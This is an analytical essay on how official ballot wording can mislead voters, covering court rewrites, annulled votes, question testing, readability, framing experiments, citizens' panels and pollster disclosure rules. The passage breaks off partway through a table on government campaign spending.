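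Missouri voters put abortion rights into the state constitution in 2024, and Republican legislators then proposed an amendment that would ban most abortions. The original ballot summary mentioned care for medical emergencies and miscarriages, but it left out that the amendment would repeal what voters had passed in 2024. As in Pennsylvania, voters weren't given the existing law. A voter who supported abortion rights could easily have mistaken the amendment for an extra protection. The courts required a rewrite of the summary.

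*Missouri courts keep rewriting 'unfair' ballot language* (Hancock, 2026) reports that judges in the state have increasingly found official summaries fail to tell voters what a measure would do, and have forced changes to the summaries of measures on redistricting as well as abortion. Republicans say the courts are overstepping.

The number of rewrites can't settle that argument. Officials could lose repeatedly because they keep writing slanted summaries and the courts correct them, or because the judges dislike their politics. The changes judges make to the text are better evidence. Adding the fact that an amendment repeals an existing right takes very little discretion. Replacing a loaded adjective takes somewhat more, and choosing which of a measure's ten provisions to mention takes a great deal. A judge who writes a whole new summary makes all of these choices, and can no more avoid framing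 the measure than the secretary of state could.

A court can avoid some of this by explaining the fault and sending the text back. Idaho's Supreme Court did that in 2026 with Proposition One, an abortion initiative. According to McCandless, in *Idaho Supreme Court rejects abortion initiative ballot language*, the court ruled unanimously that the statements telling voters what a yes or a no would do weren't clear and concise, and ordered state officials to submit new ones. In Arizona, a trial court told legislators in 2012 to revise or delete parts of an analysis, and the state Supreme Court upheld the order, as Pelander (2013) explains in *Rep Andrew Tobin v. Hon Rea*. Sending a text back leaves the drafting with people who answer to voters. But an unwilling official can make the smallest change that might pass, and every extra round uses up time before the election.

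### Removing a measure from the ballot

Massachusetts has a much harsher remedy. In June 2026 its highest court barred a proposed income tax cut from the ballot because of one phrase in the attorney general's summary.

The proposal would have lowered Massachusetts's income tax rate from 5% to 4% over three years. The state divides income into three parts. Part A is mostly interest, dividends and short-term gains, Part B is mostly wages and salaries, and Part C is long-term capital gains, such as the profit on shares held for more than a year. The proposal changed the rates for interest and dividends and for Part B but didn't mention Part C. Under an existing law, though, cutting the Part B rate automatically cuts the rate for most of Part C. The tax on a long-term gain of $100,000 would typically have fallen from $5,000 to $4,000.

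The attorney general told voters in the summary that the measure would lower taxes on interest and dividends, and on income "other than interest, dividends or capital gain income, such as wages and salaries". That wording is roughly right as a definition of Part B, but it wrongly describes what the measure would do. Georges (2026), in *Lewis Finfer & others vs. Attorney General & others*, wrote for the court that an ordinary reader would take "other than" to mean "except for" and conclude that the tax on capital gains would stay the same.

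The attorney general argued that she had at most left out a side effect. The court accepted that a summary needn't cover every consequence, but held that a writer who mentions one must get it right. It then asked whether the error was "significantly misleading" and likely to influence voters, a test that doesn't require proof that the error would change the result. Some people would care a good deal whether a tax cut also covered profits from selling shares, and it might make them more or less likely to support the cut.

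The court also considered whether voters could learn the truth elsewhere. In earlier cases it had accepted incomplete summaries because public debate and the rest of the voters' guide could supply what was missing. But it thought campaign material was unlikely to correct an outright misstatement in a summary that people trust as neutral. The proposal's text couldn't correct the error either, because it doesn't mention capital gains. The Pennsylvania vote supports some of that caution, since news coverage there may have corrected only part of the confusion.

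The court's precedents give it no power to order a new summary, and the measure's supporters asked it to let the attorney general revise hers voluntarily. The court refused because more than 85,000 people had already signed petition forms that had the faulty summary at the top and didn't include the text of the proposal. Changing the summary afterwards would have left the state with signatures from people who might have misunderstood the measure.

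That reasoning is sound, but the penalty fell on the wrong people. The supporters didn't write the summary, yet they lost their place on the ballot because an official had described their proposal badly. Nothing suggests that the attorney general did this on purpose, but the rule means that a hostile attorney general could keep a measure off the ballot by summarising it badly. Checking the summary before anyone collected signatures would have avoided the problem. Asking a few dozen people who had read it whether the tax on profits from shares would go down might well have been enough.

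### Annulling a vote

Sometimes the error comes to light only after the vote. In February 2016 the Swiss voted on an initiative to end the "marriage penalty", the higher tax some couples pay because they are married. It failed by 50.8% to 49.2%, although most cantons voted in favour. The government had told voters that the penalty affected about 80,000 couples in which both partners worked. In 2018 it admitted the real figure was about 454,000.

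In April 2019 the Federal Supreme Court annulled the result, the first time a court had done so for a national vote in Switzerland. The Swiss constitution protects the free formation of voters' opinions, and the court found that the government had seriously violated that right by giving voters a figure that was far too low. The court also considered the narrow margin. The initiative lost by about 55,000 votes out of 3.3 million, so it would have won a popular majority if about 28,000 people had changed their minds. Nobody could show that the correct figure would have persuaded that many people, but the court required only that it was possible.

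Under the Venice Commission's code, too, an appeal body must be able to annul a referendum where irregularities may have affected the outcome. This condition is sensible, because annulling a vote won by 20 points would do more harm than most mistakes in a booklet. But it means that an official can mislead voters at little legal risk when the expected margin is wide, even if the misleading text helped widen it.

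The Swiss case differs from the American ones because the wording itself was unobjectionable. The error was in a number, 80,000, which the government's own officials believed. Voters and judges depended on the government to discover and admit the error, which took more than two years. By then the debate had moved on. Although the first vote was annulled, the sponsors withdrew the initiative in 2020 before a second could take place.

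### Testing a question for bias

Britain tries to prevent such disputes by testing the question before the vote. The Electoral Commission, an independent body that oversees elections, gives its opinion on whether voters will understand a proposed referendum question. Under its guidelines, a question should be clear, simple and unambiguous, and should not mislead voters or encourage them to favour one answer.

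To find out, the Commission uses a consultant's methods. It hires researchers to hold focus groups and interviews with people of different ages, backgrounds and levels of education. The researchers ask people to answer the question and explain in their own words what they think they are deciding. They then identify which words confused people or seemed to push them towards one side. The Commission also asks campaigners and language experts for their views.

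The Scottish Government, which wanted a yes vote in the 2014 independence referendum, proposed the question "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" In January 2013 the Electoral Commission reported that people understood the question, but that some found "Do you agree" leading because it seemed to expect agreement. The Commission recommended "Should Scotland be an independent country?", and the Scottish Government accepted. The Commission also asked the British and Scottish governments to agree on what would happen after either result and to tell voters before the referendum. This would help voters understand the status quo and the alternative, which no wording of the question could have done.

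The question for the 2016 referendum on European Union (EU) membership was changed twice. In 2013 a bill in Parliament proposed to ask whether the United Kingdom should "be a member" of the EU. The Commission's researchers found that some people didn't know the country already was one, and the wording could reinforce that mistake. The Pennsylvania ballot question had the same fault, but the British found theirs in time to fix it. The government's 2015 bill therefore asked whether the country should "remain a member", with yes and no as the answers.

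The Commission tested that version too. It was clearer, but it named only one of the two options, and campaigners for leaving objected that "yes" meant staying. The Commission recommended naming both options in the question and replacing "yes" and "no" with "Remain a member of the European Union" and "Leave the European Union". The government accepted this as well. Leave won by 52% to 48%. Nobody can say how the vote would have gone with the earlier question, but a two-point shift would have been enough to change the result.

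The Commission learned from testing that "Do you agree" makes people want to agree, and removed it, whereas a consultant who learned the same about a phrase in a focus group would keep it. This suggests that the problem is not testing itself but who does it and what they are looking for. Officials who never test their text can still mislead people, as the Massachusetts attorney general did, and will find out later.

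The few dozen interviews used in the British method can show that a phrase strikes some people as biased, but they can't show how many votes it would change, or detect a bias that people don't notice. A split-sample experiment could measure the effect, though the Commission would still need a standard for choosing between the versions. It could give each group a clarity test and keep the title that produces the most correct answers. That would be better than picking the title with the lowest support, which may be low only because the title is obscure.

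The Commission can also only advise, so either government could have kept its own question. Both took the Commission's advice, perhaps because rejecting it in public would have been embarrassing.

### Neutral text that few people can read

Officials who avoid slanted language often write text that is hard to understand. In 2024 Baltimore asked voters to approve changes to the rules for its harbour parkland that would make room for apartments. The question was a single sentence of more than a hundred words, most of them about street names and shorelines. A trial judge found that voters couldn't easily understand it, but Maryland's Supreme Court let the vote go ahead, and the measure passed.

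Ballot questions in American elections are normally hard to read. The titles of the 164 statewide measures in 2026 were on average at a graduate-school reading level, according to Ballotpedia's *The Average 2026 Ballot Measure Is Written at a Graduate-School Reading Level* (2026). The average reading level was 19 years of education in 2023, 16 in 2024, and higher again in 2025, according to Ballotpedia (2025). Only 14% of American adults aged 25 or over had an advanced degree in 2022.

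Colorado had the hardest questions in 2026, at the level of a 33rd grade, as Alvarez (2026), in *Colorado's ballot questions require a 33rd-grade reading level. Seriously*, reports. American schools stop at the 12th grade, so the number needs some explanation. It comes from the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which Ballotpedia uses to estimate how many years of education a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

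Colorado writes each ballot title as one long question. Under the Flesch-Kincaid grade-level formula, a 76-word sentence averaging 1.6 syllables per word scores 29.6 + 18.9 − 15.6, or about 33. The same words divided into five sentences score about 9. Much of Colorado's very high score may therefore come from putting the whole title in one sentence, and the state could lower the score a great deal by using shorter sentences, without simplifying the ideas.

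The formula also can't detect a misleading text. Ballotpedia's *Ballot measure readability scores, 2026* (2026) warns that the formula ignores how complex the ideas are. It ignores missing facts too. Deleting the judges' current retirement age from Pennsylvania's question shortened the sentence, which normally improves the score, but more people misunderstood it.

Nevertheless, hard text seems to discourage people from voting on a measure. Shauna Reilly and Sean Richey compared the reading grade levels of 1,211 statewide measures from 1997 to 2007 with how often people who cast a ballot skipped the question, and found that voters skipped the less readable measures more often. This is a correlation, and complicated policies may put people off even when they are described well. But it agrees with Shulman's experiment on plain wording. An official who is barred from writing a hostile summary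 can therefore hurt a measure by writing an unreadable one, and a court that looks only for partisan language will probably approve it.

A legal limit on reading difficulty seems to help. Oklahoma requires ballot titles at an eighth-grade level, and Reilly and Richey found an average grade level of 9 there, the lowest of any state in their study, compared with 27 in Colorado. Jesse Paul of The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that a proposal for an eighth-grade limit in Colorado qualified for the November 2026 ballot. Such a limit would make official text easier to read, but it would not stop an official from choosing which facts to include. A state would still need someone to check what readers believe after reading the text.

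## Do opposing arguments and citizens' panels cancel the effect of tested wording?

Opposing arguments and citizens' panels cancel much of the effect of tested wording for the voters who receive them. But many voters never see them, and the side that answers a tested wording often has less money or a weaker argument. Courts and election commissions try to correct the official text. Other safeguards instead give voters information that the text's drafter doesn't control, such as an endorsement, an opponent's argument or a statement by a panel of ordinary citizens.

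### Endorsements next to the ballot text

Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan tested the simplest version in a survey experiment in the summer of 2010. A survey company invited 9,213 members of its randomly recruited online panel, and 6,101 took part. Each person considered two ballot measures, one to ban same-sex marriage and one to restore public funding for abortions.

Burnett and Kogan based both measures on real ones and randomly gave people one of two descriptions of each. For the marriage measure, one description came from an early version of California's Proposition 8 and presented the measure as a limit on marriage. The other came from the 2008 ballot version and said the measure would eliminate same-sex couples' right to marry. The real versions also gave different estimates of the cost to government, so the researchers told everyone there would be no cost. Separately, they randomly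 chose some people to see which prominent interest groups had endorsed each side.

The description changed how people voted when they saw no endorsements, but its effect was much smaller when they did. Burnett said in *Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast* (Lucas, 2026) that he and Kogan had picked issues on which most voters' views should have been hard to change. The effect without endorsements is therefore more worrying than it would be for a measure on judges' pensions, and the smaller effect with them is more encouraging, because an endorsement takes only a few seconds to read.

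Voters seldom make more effort than that. In a smaller 2012 experiment, Burnett and Kogan put a highlighted link to the measure's full text directly below the description, and only 6% of people clicked it.

In a real election, though, nobody shows the endorsements to every voter. Burnett and McCubbins studied three ballot measures in *When Common Wisdom Is Neither Common nor Wisdom* and found that voters made only limited use of endorsements, although political scientists commonly assume that voters rely on them. An endorsement also helps only people who know what the group stands for. A campaign that can test titles can also test names for its own committee, and a voter learns much less from "Parents for Safe Classrooms" than from the name of a well-known union or church.

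### An accidental experiment in Fresno County

California's 2010 election tested ballot wording with real votes. Courts had ordered changes to the ballot language of two statewide measures, but Fresno County failed to make them, so its voters received the old text while the rest of the state received the new one. Proposition 22, which concerned how the state and local governments share tax revenue, got little attention. Proposition 23 would have suspended the state's global-warming law, and both sides campaigned hard. The old text for Proposition 23 said the law applied to "major polluters", which the court had changed to "major sources of emissions".

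*Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior* (Binder, Childers and Johnson, 2015) compared Fresno's votes with those elsewhere. The wording affected the vote on Proposition 22 but had no statistically significant effect on the vote on Proposition 23. The two measures differed in subject as well as the attention they received, so the researchers also ran a survey with the same texts in an area where neither measure was prominent. They conclude that wording matters as long as a measure is fairly obscure.

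That conclusion fits the experiment with endorsements, but it is based on one county and two measures. Fresno's voters differ from other Californians, and the researchers had to allow for that. An effect of one or two points would decide some elections but would be hard to detect in a comparison like this.

In April 2026, for example, Virginians voted on new congressional districts that would help the Democrats. In the ballot question, the Democratic legislature described the districts as a way to "restore fairness in the upcoming elections". Republicans drew attention to the wording by challenging it in court, but the measure still passed with 51%. (The state's highest court later found that the legislature had not followed the proper procedure.) Burnett told Lucas that nobody can know whether wording changed a particular result, but that in a close election it would be safe to infer that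 it matters. That goes slightly too far, because a close result shows that a small effect would have been enough to change the outcome, but not that the wording had any effect.

### Why a second argument helps

Political scientists often describe an opinion as a weighted sum:

opinion = *v*₁*w*₁ + *v*₂*w*₂ + …

Each *v* is how good or bad the proposal seems in one respect, and each *w* is the weight the person gives that respect. A message can raise a new consideration or change the weights of existing ones.

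Suppose a voter rates the $40 million school loan at +3 for making schools safer and −4 for raising taxes. On reflection, the voter would weigh the two equally and vote no, because 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 4 = −0.5. A title about leaking roofs raises the weight on safety to 0.8 and lowers the weight on taxes to 0.2. The sum becomes 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 4 = +1.6, which makes the vote a yes. If opponents then talk about taxes until the weights are equal again, the voter goes back to no, with both ratings unchanged throughout.

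Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault found this pattern in experiments published in 2004. In one, they asked whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a rally. 85% were in favour when the question began with the importance of free speech, but only 45% when it began with the risk of violence. Until then, researchers had usually shown people one argument or the other, which is unlike most political debate. Sniderman and Theriault also gave some people both arguments, and these people tended to choose the side that matched their existing values.

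Later studies mostly agree. In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner combined 138 experiments on political framing. They found that framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes overall, but small effects in studies where people saw competing frames. Its effects on behaviour were negligible.

Hearing both sides still does not make up for a missing fact. In the Pennsylvania vote on judges' retirement, a debate about the wisdom of older judges would not have told voters that the existing limit was 70. Opponents had to say so explicitly. Sniderman and Theriault found that hearing competing arguments helps people apply their values, but this is useful only if they know what the proposal would do.

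### When the two sides are unequal

In 2007 Dennis Chong and James Druckman asked what happens when one argument is stronger than the opposing one. They first had people rate arguments for and against a plan to limit urban growth. People rated preserving open space as a strong argument for the plan and economic cost as a strong argument against it. They rated two others as weak, one saying that the plan would build stronger communities and the other that voters weren't competent to decide such a technical matter. The researchers then randomly gave other people different combinations of these arguments, sometimes repeating one, and compared their opinions with those of a group that had seen no arguments.

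Two strong opposing arguments roughly cancelled each other out. A strong argument beat a weak one, even when people saw the weak one twice. Sometimes the weak argument backfired, and people moved further towards the opposing strong argument than if they had seen only the strong one.

This is a problem for anyone who relies on open debate as a safeguard. A consultant who has tested twenty messages will campaign on a strong one. Opponents who are volunteers with no polling budget may answer with a weak one and hurt their own side. Chong and Druckman counted an argument as strong if people found it persuasive. They didn't measure whether it was sound, so a frightening falsehood could easily score higher than a dull, accurate point about interest payments.

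Whether opposing arguments cancel the effect of tested wording also depends on money. In the school loan example, the voter switches to no only when the weight on safety falls below four-sevenths, or about 0.57. Opponents who can afford only one leaflet might bring it down from 0.8 to 0.65. The sum would then be 1.95 − 1.4 = +0.55, so the voter would still say yes. Chong and Wolinsky-Nahmias studied campaigns over growth and conservation measures in Oregon, New Mexico and Arizona. They argue that real campaigns often fail to give the public a balanced debate, because only one side is heard or one side has far more money and organisation. Even on Proposition 23, where the wording seemed to make no difference, opponents outspent supporters by more than two to one.

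Timing can add to the advantage. In Druckman's health-care experiment, people who could choose what to read stuck to the first argument they had met. A campaign that starts early with a tested message may therefore win over people whom a later reply won't reach, however good.

Campaigners for an obscure measure may face no organised opponents. The same would be true of most texts that an AI system drafted for ratification, unless somebody paid people to oppose them.

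### Arguments printed for every voter

Some American states try to guarantee both sides of a ballot measure a hearing by printing their arguments in an official pamphlet. California's voter guide gives each side up to 500 words and then up to 250 words to rebut the other. Oregon lets members of the public place arguments for or against a measure in its pamphlet if they pay a fee or collect enough signatures.

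Oregon also makes opponents share the job of explaining a measure. According to the Oregon Legislative Policy and Research Office's *Direct Democracy in Oregon* (2020), a committee of five writes an impartial statement of up to 500 words. The sponsors choose two members, the secretary of state appoints two opponents, and those four choose the fifth. The secretary of state holds a public hearing, and anyone whose suggestions the committee ignores can ask the state's Supreme Court for a different statement. Neither side can outvote the other without the support of the fifth member, whom both sides helped choose, whereas the majority of the legislators who explained Arizona's Proposition 212 could outvote the minority on their own.

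In an experiment with ballot propositions, Lesenyie (*Ads and Editorials*) found that seeing both sides' arguments first makes an interest group's advertisements less persuasive.

An official pamphlet gives the weaker side space it might not be able to buy, but it doesn't improve the arguments. Each side can fill its space with phrases from its own message tests. Voters then have to choose between two skilful arguments, and nobody has checked which facts both left out. A state also can't make people read the pamphlet.

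### Oregon's citizens' panels

Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review gives voters a third view of a measure, from a small group of ordinary voters who have spent several days studying it. According to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review Commission*, a state commission picks one or more citizens' initiatives and recruits a separate panel of 18 to 24 people for each. The members reflect the state's voters in location, party, voting frequency and age. They receive the state's average wage and their travel costs.

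The panel meets for three to five consecutive days and holds public hearings. Supporters and opponents of the measure get equal time unless most of the panellists decide otherwise, and two trained moderators run the sessions. The panellists then write a statement of key findings, the case for the measure and the case against it, each in no more than 250 words. The advocates who testified may comment on the two cases but can't rewrite them. The state prints the results in the pamphlet it sends to every registered voter.

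In 2010 a panel of 24 reviewed Measure 73, which set longer minimum sentences for some repeat sex offenders and required jail for repeat drunk drivers. According to Citizens' Initiative Review's *CIR Statements 2010 2018* (2021), 21 panellists agreed that mandatory minimum sentences had not proved a significant deterrent to these crimes. Twenty agreed that, as an "unintended consequence", 15- to 17-year-olds could face 25 years in prison. A short ballot title can easily omit the risk to teenagers, and a campaign for the measure would have no reason to mention it.

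The phrase "unintended consequence" is a frame, because it encourages readers to see a mistake where a supporter might see a deliberate choice. Laypeople can't write neutral text any more than judges can, but they have no client, and readers can see from the printed vote that four of the 24 did not agree.

### What the statements do to knowledge and votes

People who read a panel's statement do learn from it. Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues found this by pooling experiments on 13 reviews held between 2010 and 2018, in which 10,872 registered voters judged a total of 82 factual claims about the measures. The gain in knowledge was larger among voters with more faith in this kind of deliberation. The researchers found little sign that people accepted only the facts that suited their side, which is the usual worry about correcting voters' beliefs.

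The statements can also change votes. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* (2018) describes an online experiment in which reading the statement on Measure 73 changed how people weighed competing values, what they knew and how they meant to vote. In a summary for the LSE, the researchers say reading it doubled the number of people who were at least leaning against the measure. A telephone survey found a similar association among actual voters, though with some mixed results. People who choose to read such a statement may also differ from those who don't.

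Measure 73 still passed, with about 57% of the vote, and the researchers' surveys suggest one reason is that most voters hadn't read the panel's statement. Just over 40% of voters became aware of the review that year, and most of those said they had read the statement. Suppose a tested title adds 8 points to a measure's support, and reading the statement removes all of that effect. If 30% of voters read it, the title still adds 5.6 points across the electorate.

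Readers seem to find the panels' statements more useful on some ballot measures than on others. In surveys on four Oregon measures from 2012 and 2014, 73% of readers said the statement on a change to corporate tax refunds was at least somewhat helpful in deciding how to vote. Only 58% said so for the labelling of genetically modified food, a subject of heavy advertising. Panels may add most where voters have heard least, which would fit these results, but four measures are too few to establish it.

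Nobody can prove that the new votes were better, because there is no independent standard for the right political judgment, as the researchers acknowledge in their LSE summary. But the experiments found that people's factual beliefs became more accurate. That makes the change in votes easier to defend than one that a consultant wins with a better phrase.

### Who pays for the panels, and do they still meet?

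The programme's founders, Ned Crosby and Pat Benn, first tried to persuade Washington state to adopt it. When a bill there stalled, they turned to Oregon and, with two recent graduates, set up and funded a non-profit, Healthy Democracy Oregon, according to Philanthropy Northwest's *Bright Spot in Oregon*. Oregon's legislature authorised a trial for the 2010 election and made the programme permanent in 2011.

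The state did not pay for the panels. The commission may not take money from political committees, companies or unions. This protects it from the campaigns but also rules out the richest donors in Oregon politics, so it has depended on foundations and individuals. According to an Oregon Legislature document, it had no dedicated revenue or permanent staff and relied on Healthy Democracy Oregon to raise its money. Under the law reproduced in Public.Law's *ORS 250.149*, the commission must determine four months before each general election whether it has enough money to hold any panels.

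Oregon's citizens' panels held no statewide review in 2018 or 2020. The law that set them up is still in force, and the Oregon Secretary of State (2026) kept a section for the commission in that year's pamphlet manual. But Nesbitt (2026) notes in *Are we letting Oregon's initiative process become a playground for political weirdness?* that no citizens' initiative qualified for the state's 2026 ballot, for the first time since 1966. The panels review only citizens' initiatives, so they had nothing to review that year. The programme has been idle in at least three of the last five general elections.

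Besides lacking money, the programme faced objections from a progressive coalition led by professional election consultants, although most of the coalition's members liked the programme. The consultants had an obvious interest in objecting, since campaigns cannot test or buy the statement that a panel puts in every voter's pamphlet.

The rules also don't ensure a panel for the measures on which voters may need one most. When Oregon's legislature puts its own proposal to the voters, it can write the ballot title and summary itself, and no panel reviews the measure. When choosing among citizens' initiatives, the commission must by law consider a measure's cost, whether it changes the constitution and whether there is money for a review. It doesn't have to look for obscure measures, even though wording had its clearest effect in Fresno on an obscure measure.

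### Deliberative polls

The deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, uses a larger sample and has a different purpose, which is to find out what the public would think if it had time to study the subject. Organisers survey a random sample and invite its members, usually a few hundred, to meet for a weekend. Participants receive briefing materials that people from opposing sides have checked. They talk in small groups with moderators, question experts who disagree with one another, and then answer the original survey again.

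Opinions can change a lot. In 2019, more than 500 American voters met near Dallas for an event called America in One Room. Among the Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% before the event to 40% afterwards. Among the Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. Opinions changed much less in a control group of voters who stayed at home, so outside events don't explain the shifts.

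Such a poll gives an independent estimate of informed opinion, which a message test does not. If a school loan has much less support in a deliberative sample than under its tested title, the title has probably won some approval that people would withdraw after studying the loan more closely. The gap could also arise because people willing to give up a weekend differ from other voters, or because group members pressured one another, so a council would also need a control group.

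Whoever writes the briefing materials has much of the power that a drafter has over a title. In the late 1990s, Texas electricity companies paid for a series of deliberative polls of their customers, in which the share willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. The companies had a stake in the answers, so advisory groups that included consumer advocates and environmentalists reviewed the briefing materials to keep the companies from steering the result.

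Even a perfectly balanced poll informs only the people who take part. Oregon's citizens' panels tried to pass on what they had learned to other voters in about a page of the pamphlet, but voters who never opened it had only the ballot language and whatever the campaigns had told them.

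## What rules bind pollsters, consultants and governments that campaign?

Pollsters are supposed to explain how they produced the results they publish, consultants may not disguise persuasion as research, and in some countries governments may not spend public money to win a vote. These rules have exposed some misleading claims and stopped some improper spending, but usually late. They govern persuaders, while court-ordered titles and citizens' panels change what voters read. None of these measures requires a campaign to reveal the wordings it tested and discarded.

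### The Contract with America

In September 1994 more than 300 Republican candidates for the House of Representatives signed the "Contract with America", a promise to bring ten bills to a vote within 100 days if their party won control. Before the November election, the pollster Frank Luntz reported that at least 60% of the public favoured each element. If that was true, members of the new majority could vote for all ten bills believing that most Americans wanted them.

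Luntz had apparently tested the appeal of slogans for the Contract, not the popularity of its policies, as Frank Greve of the Knight-Ridder newspapers reported in November 1995. The party's own advertisement shows how much a slogan could differ from the policy behind it. In *The Capitol Steps Contract and Cynicism in Washington, DC*, Gingrich (1994), then the second-ranking Republican in the House, read the advertisement to the chamber five days before the signing. Its eighth item promised to "slash regulations that strangle small business" and to make investing easier, to create jobs and raise wages. Later in the speech he listed what the bill contained, including a cut in capital gains tax, a "regulatory budget" and compensation for "private property takings". A person could agree with every word of the slogan and still oppose the tax cut. The ninth item promised to stop "frivolous lawsuits",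 and few people would defend lawsuits described that way.

In an independent December survey by the Pew Research Center (1994), most people agreed with the Contract's priorities. But Pew also asked about 14 government programmes, and at least 63% wanted spending on each to rise or stay the same. Many of these people presumably also liked the Contract's first item, that government should "live within its means". The conflict appeared once Congress had to write the details. Time's *The Rebels with Cold Feet* reported in 1995 that Republicans were balking at term limits and at welfare cuts for unmarried mothers. It also reported that more than 100 House Republicans had turned against the Contract's $500 tax credit for each child because they thought it gave too much to people with high incomes.

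Accounts differ on whether polls also shaped the Contract's content. Time said Luntz helped draft it. The Republican pollster David Winston recalls in *The Contract with America* that Gingrich trusted his own sense of public opinion over any pollster's when developing the content, and that his team held only a handful of focus groups. Roll Call's *Pollster Luntz Inspires Love-Hate Sentiments* (2004) reports that people were still arguing about Luntz's exact role ten years after the election.

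### The reprimand

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters, opened an inquiry into Luntz in January 1996 after one of its members complained. According to AAPOR (1997), for about a year he ignored its requests for basic facts, such as the wording of his questions. He then supplied some of the information but refused to let AAPOR publish any of it, arguing that the results were proprietary, although he had been discussing his conclusions in public for nearly two years. In April 1997 AAPOR announced that he had violated its code of ethics.

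AAPOR ruled only that Luntz had refused to disclose his methods, not that his 60% figure was wrong. Without seeing the poll questions, outsiders could not judge the figure. AAPOR's objection to the "proprietary" defence seems right, because a pollster who uses a result in a public argument has a much weaker case for keeping its basis private.

The ruling came two years after the House had finished voting on the Contract's ten bills. One pollster complained on AAPOR's mailing list (*April 1997 archive*, 1997) that even Luntz's "admission of his bogus methods" had come too late to affect those votes. Others on the list welcomed the reprimand, but a market researcher at Stanford University wondered why reputable broadcasters still gave Luntz so much airtime.

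The penalty was also light. Luntz was not a member of AAPOR, so it could not expel him. The same month, the Christian Coalition, a conservative lobby group, released a new Luntz poll in which 80% of Americans saw a "moral crisis". This time the press release gave the sample size, the dates, the margin of error and the wording of several questions. Readers could therefore see that some of the high scores came from asking people to agree or disagree with a single favourable description. Politicians also kept hiring him. Roll Call found that many Republican lawmakers who had clashed with Luntz or heard complaints about him still wanted his advice on messages.

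### What pollsters must disclose now

*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (AAPOR, 2026) requires pollsters who release results to say immediately who paid for the research, how they found and weighted the sample, how many people answered and when. They must also give the exact wording of any questionnaire "from which results are reported" and disclose anything respondents heard beforehand that might have influenced them. Pollsters must provide other details within 30 days of a request. If clients distort the findings, pollsters must correct the distortion.

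The 2026 code also covers answers that an AI system generates in place of human respondents. Pollsters must identify such answers, may not call the people the AI imitates "participants", and may not call the resulting data a "poll". A developer who followed these rules could not describe a reward model's predictions as a poll showing public support.

If Luntz had followed this code in 1994, anyone could have compared his questions with the ten bills before the election. But a disclosure rule helps only if pollsters accept that it applies to them. In 2006 the American Medical Association published an internet poll about students' spring break, and someone asked for the details that AAPOR's code requires. The association replied that the poll was "not academic research" but the kind that politicians and nonprofits use, according to Mystery Pollster (2006), a blog about polling. Readers needed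 to know that the poll's vendor had recruited respondents from a volunteer panel that anyone could join.

Disclosure also doesn't guarantee that a poll is any good. AAPOR (2009) criticised Strategic Vision, an Atlanta company, for repeatedly refusing to release essential facts about polls it had published before the 2008 presidential primaries in New Hampshire and Wisconsin. The company eventually responded, but left out its response rates and how it had weighted the data. In Research Live's *AAPOR calls out Strategic Vision over poll disclosure*, the chair of AAPOR's standards committee stressed that the investigation had not considered the polls' accuracy or the company's integrity.

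AAPOR has also tried to reward openness. Its *Transparency Initiative* describes a voluntary scheme, open to polling organisations since 2014. An applicant submits two reports that meet the disclosure standards, and AAPOR checks two more every two years. Members may use the scheme's logo in their advertising. AAPOR doesn't assess the quality of their methods, and it keeps the submitted reports confidential unless the organisation agrees to release them. News organisations can use the logo to screen pollsters, but a pollster that prefers secrecy can choose not to join.

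AAPOR's *Schedule of Procedures for Code Violations* lets anyone file a complaint against any pollster, whether or not the pollster is a member. A committee of three to five members investigates, and the association's council decides. The council can censure a pollster publicly or privately, and can suspend or expel members. If it chooses private censure, it tells the person who complained only that it decided to take no public action.

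Public censure is a serious threat to a pollster who sells accuracy to newspapers, but less so to a message consultant, whose clients want phrases that work. "If you can abide the messenger, the message is helpful," Representative Deborah Pryce told Roll Call about Luntz.

The code exempts private message tests from public disclosure because it treats them as the client's property. A pollster must explain the methods to the client but keep the findings confidential unless the client authorises their release. A pollster who told voters which titles for a school loan had lost in testing, without the client's permission, would break the code.

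This makes sense for ordinary polls, since an unpublished number can't mislead the public. But after a message test, the client releases the winning phrase to every voter the campaign can afford to contact, and nobody has to publish the numbers behind it.

### Persuasion disguised as a survey

In May 1996, 31 leading pollsters signed a letter condemning push polls, mass calls that pass off persuasion as research. The consultants' trade association, the AAPC, endorsed the letter in its *Statement on Push Polling*. According to the letter, real pollsters name the firm making the call, interview between about 300 and 1,000 people, and usually spend 5 to 30 minutes with each. Push pollsters generally give no name or a false one, call as many voters as they can, and finish in a minute or less.

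The AAPC considers telephone persuasion a legitimate part of campaigning, but objects when callers pose as researchers, hide the sponsor or give voters false or misleading information. A campaign that avoids these practices can therefore use message testing to find its most damaging attack and then telephone every voter with it.

The pollsters' letter also said that, to their knowledge, no firm did both kinds of work. That is true only if push polling is defined narrowly. *When Push Comes to Poll* also applies the term to an "agenda-driven survey", in which a pollster reads people heavily biased descriptions of the candidates and then asks how they will vote. The campaign publishes the result to impress donors and reporters. The article mentions a 1994 race for a House seat in Missouri, where Luntz found the Republican, Ron Freeman, eight points ahead of the Democrat, Karen McCarthy, who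 won.

A survey like this could pass all the letter's tests by naming its firm, using a small random sample and conducting long interviews. AAPOR's rule on disclosing what respondents heard beforehand is a better safeguard, because a reader who saw the biased descriptions would know to ignore the result.

The AAPC enforces its ethics code only against its own members, who sign it every year. Penalties range from a reprimand to expulsion. A complainant must describe the conduct, identify the provision that the member may have broken, and file within 180 days of when they learned, or should have learned, about the conduct. The AAPC says that it is "not an investigative body" and that it won't disclose what it is doing about a complaint. This process can work for a recorded phone call that a voter found offensive, but hardly for a misleading phrase that a consultant chose in private, because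 outsiders would have no evidence of how the consultant chose it.

### When the government campaigns with public money

A government that puts a proposal to voters has an advantage over other campaigners because it can fund persuasion with public money, including taxes its opponents pay. Courts and auditors have set different limits on this spending.

| Case | What the public body paid for | What it may and may not do |
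| --- | --- | --- |
| *Stanson v. Mott*, California, 1976 | Material promoting a $250 million loan for parks | It may present the facts fairly but may not campaign |
| *McKenna*, Ireland, 1995 | A £500,000 campaign for a yes vote on allowing divorce | It may inform voters but may not fund one side |
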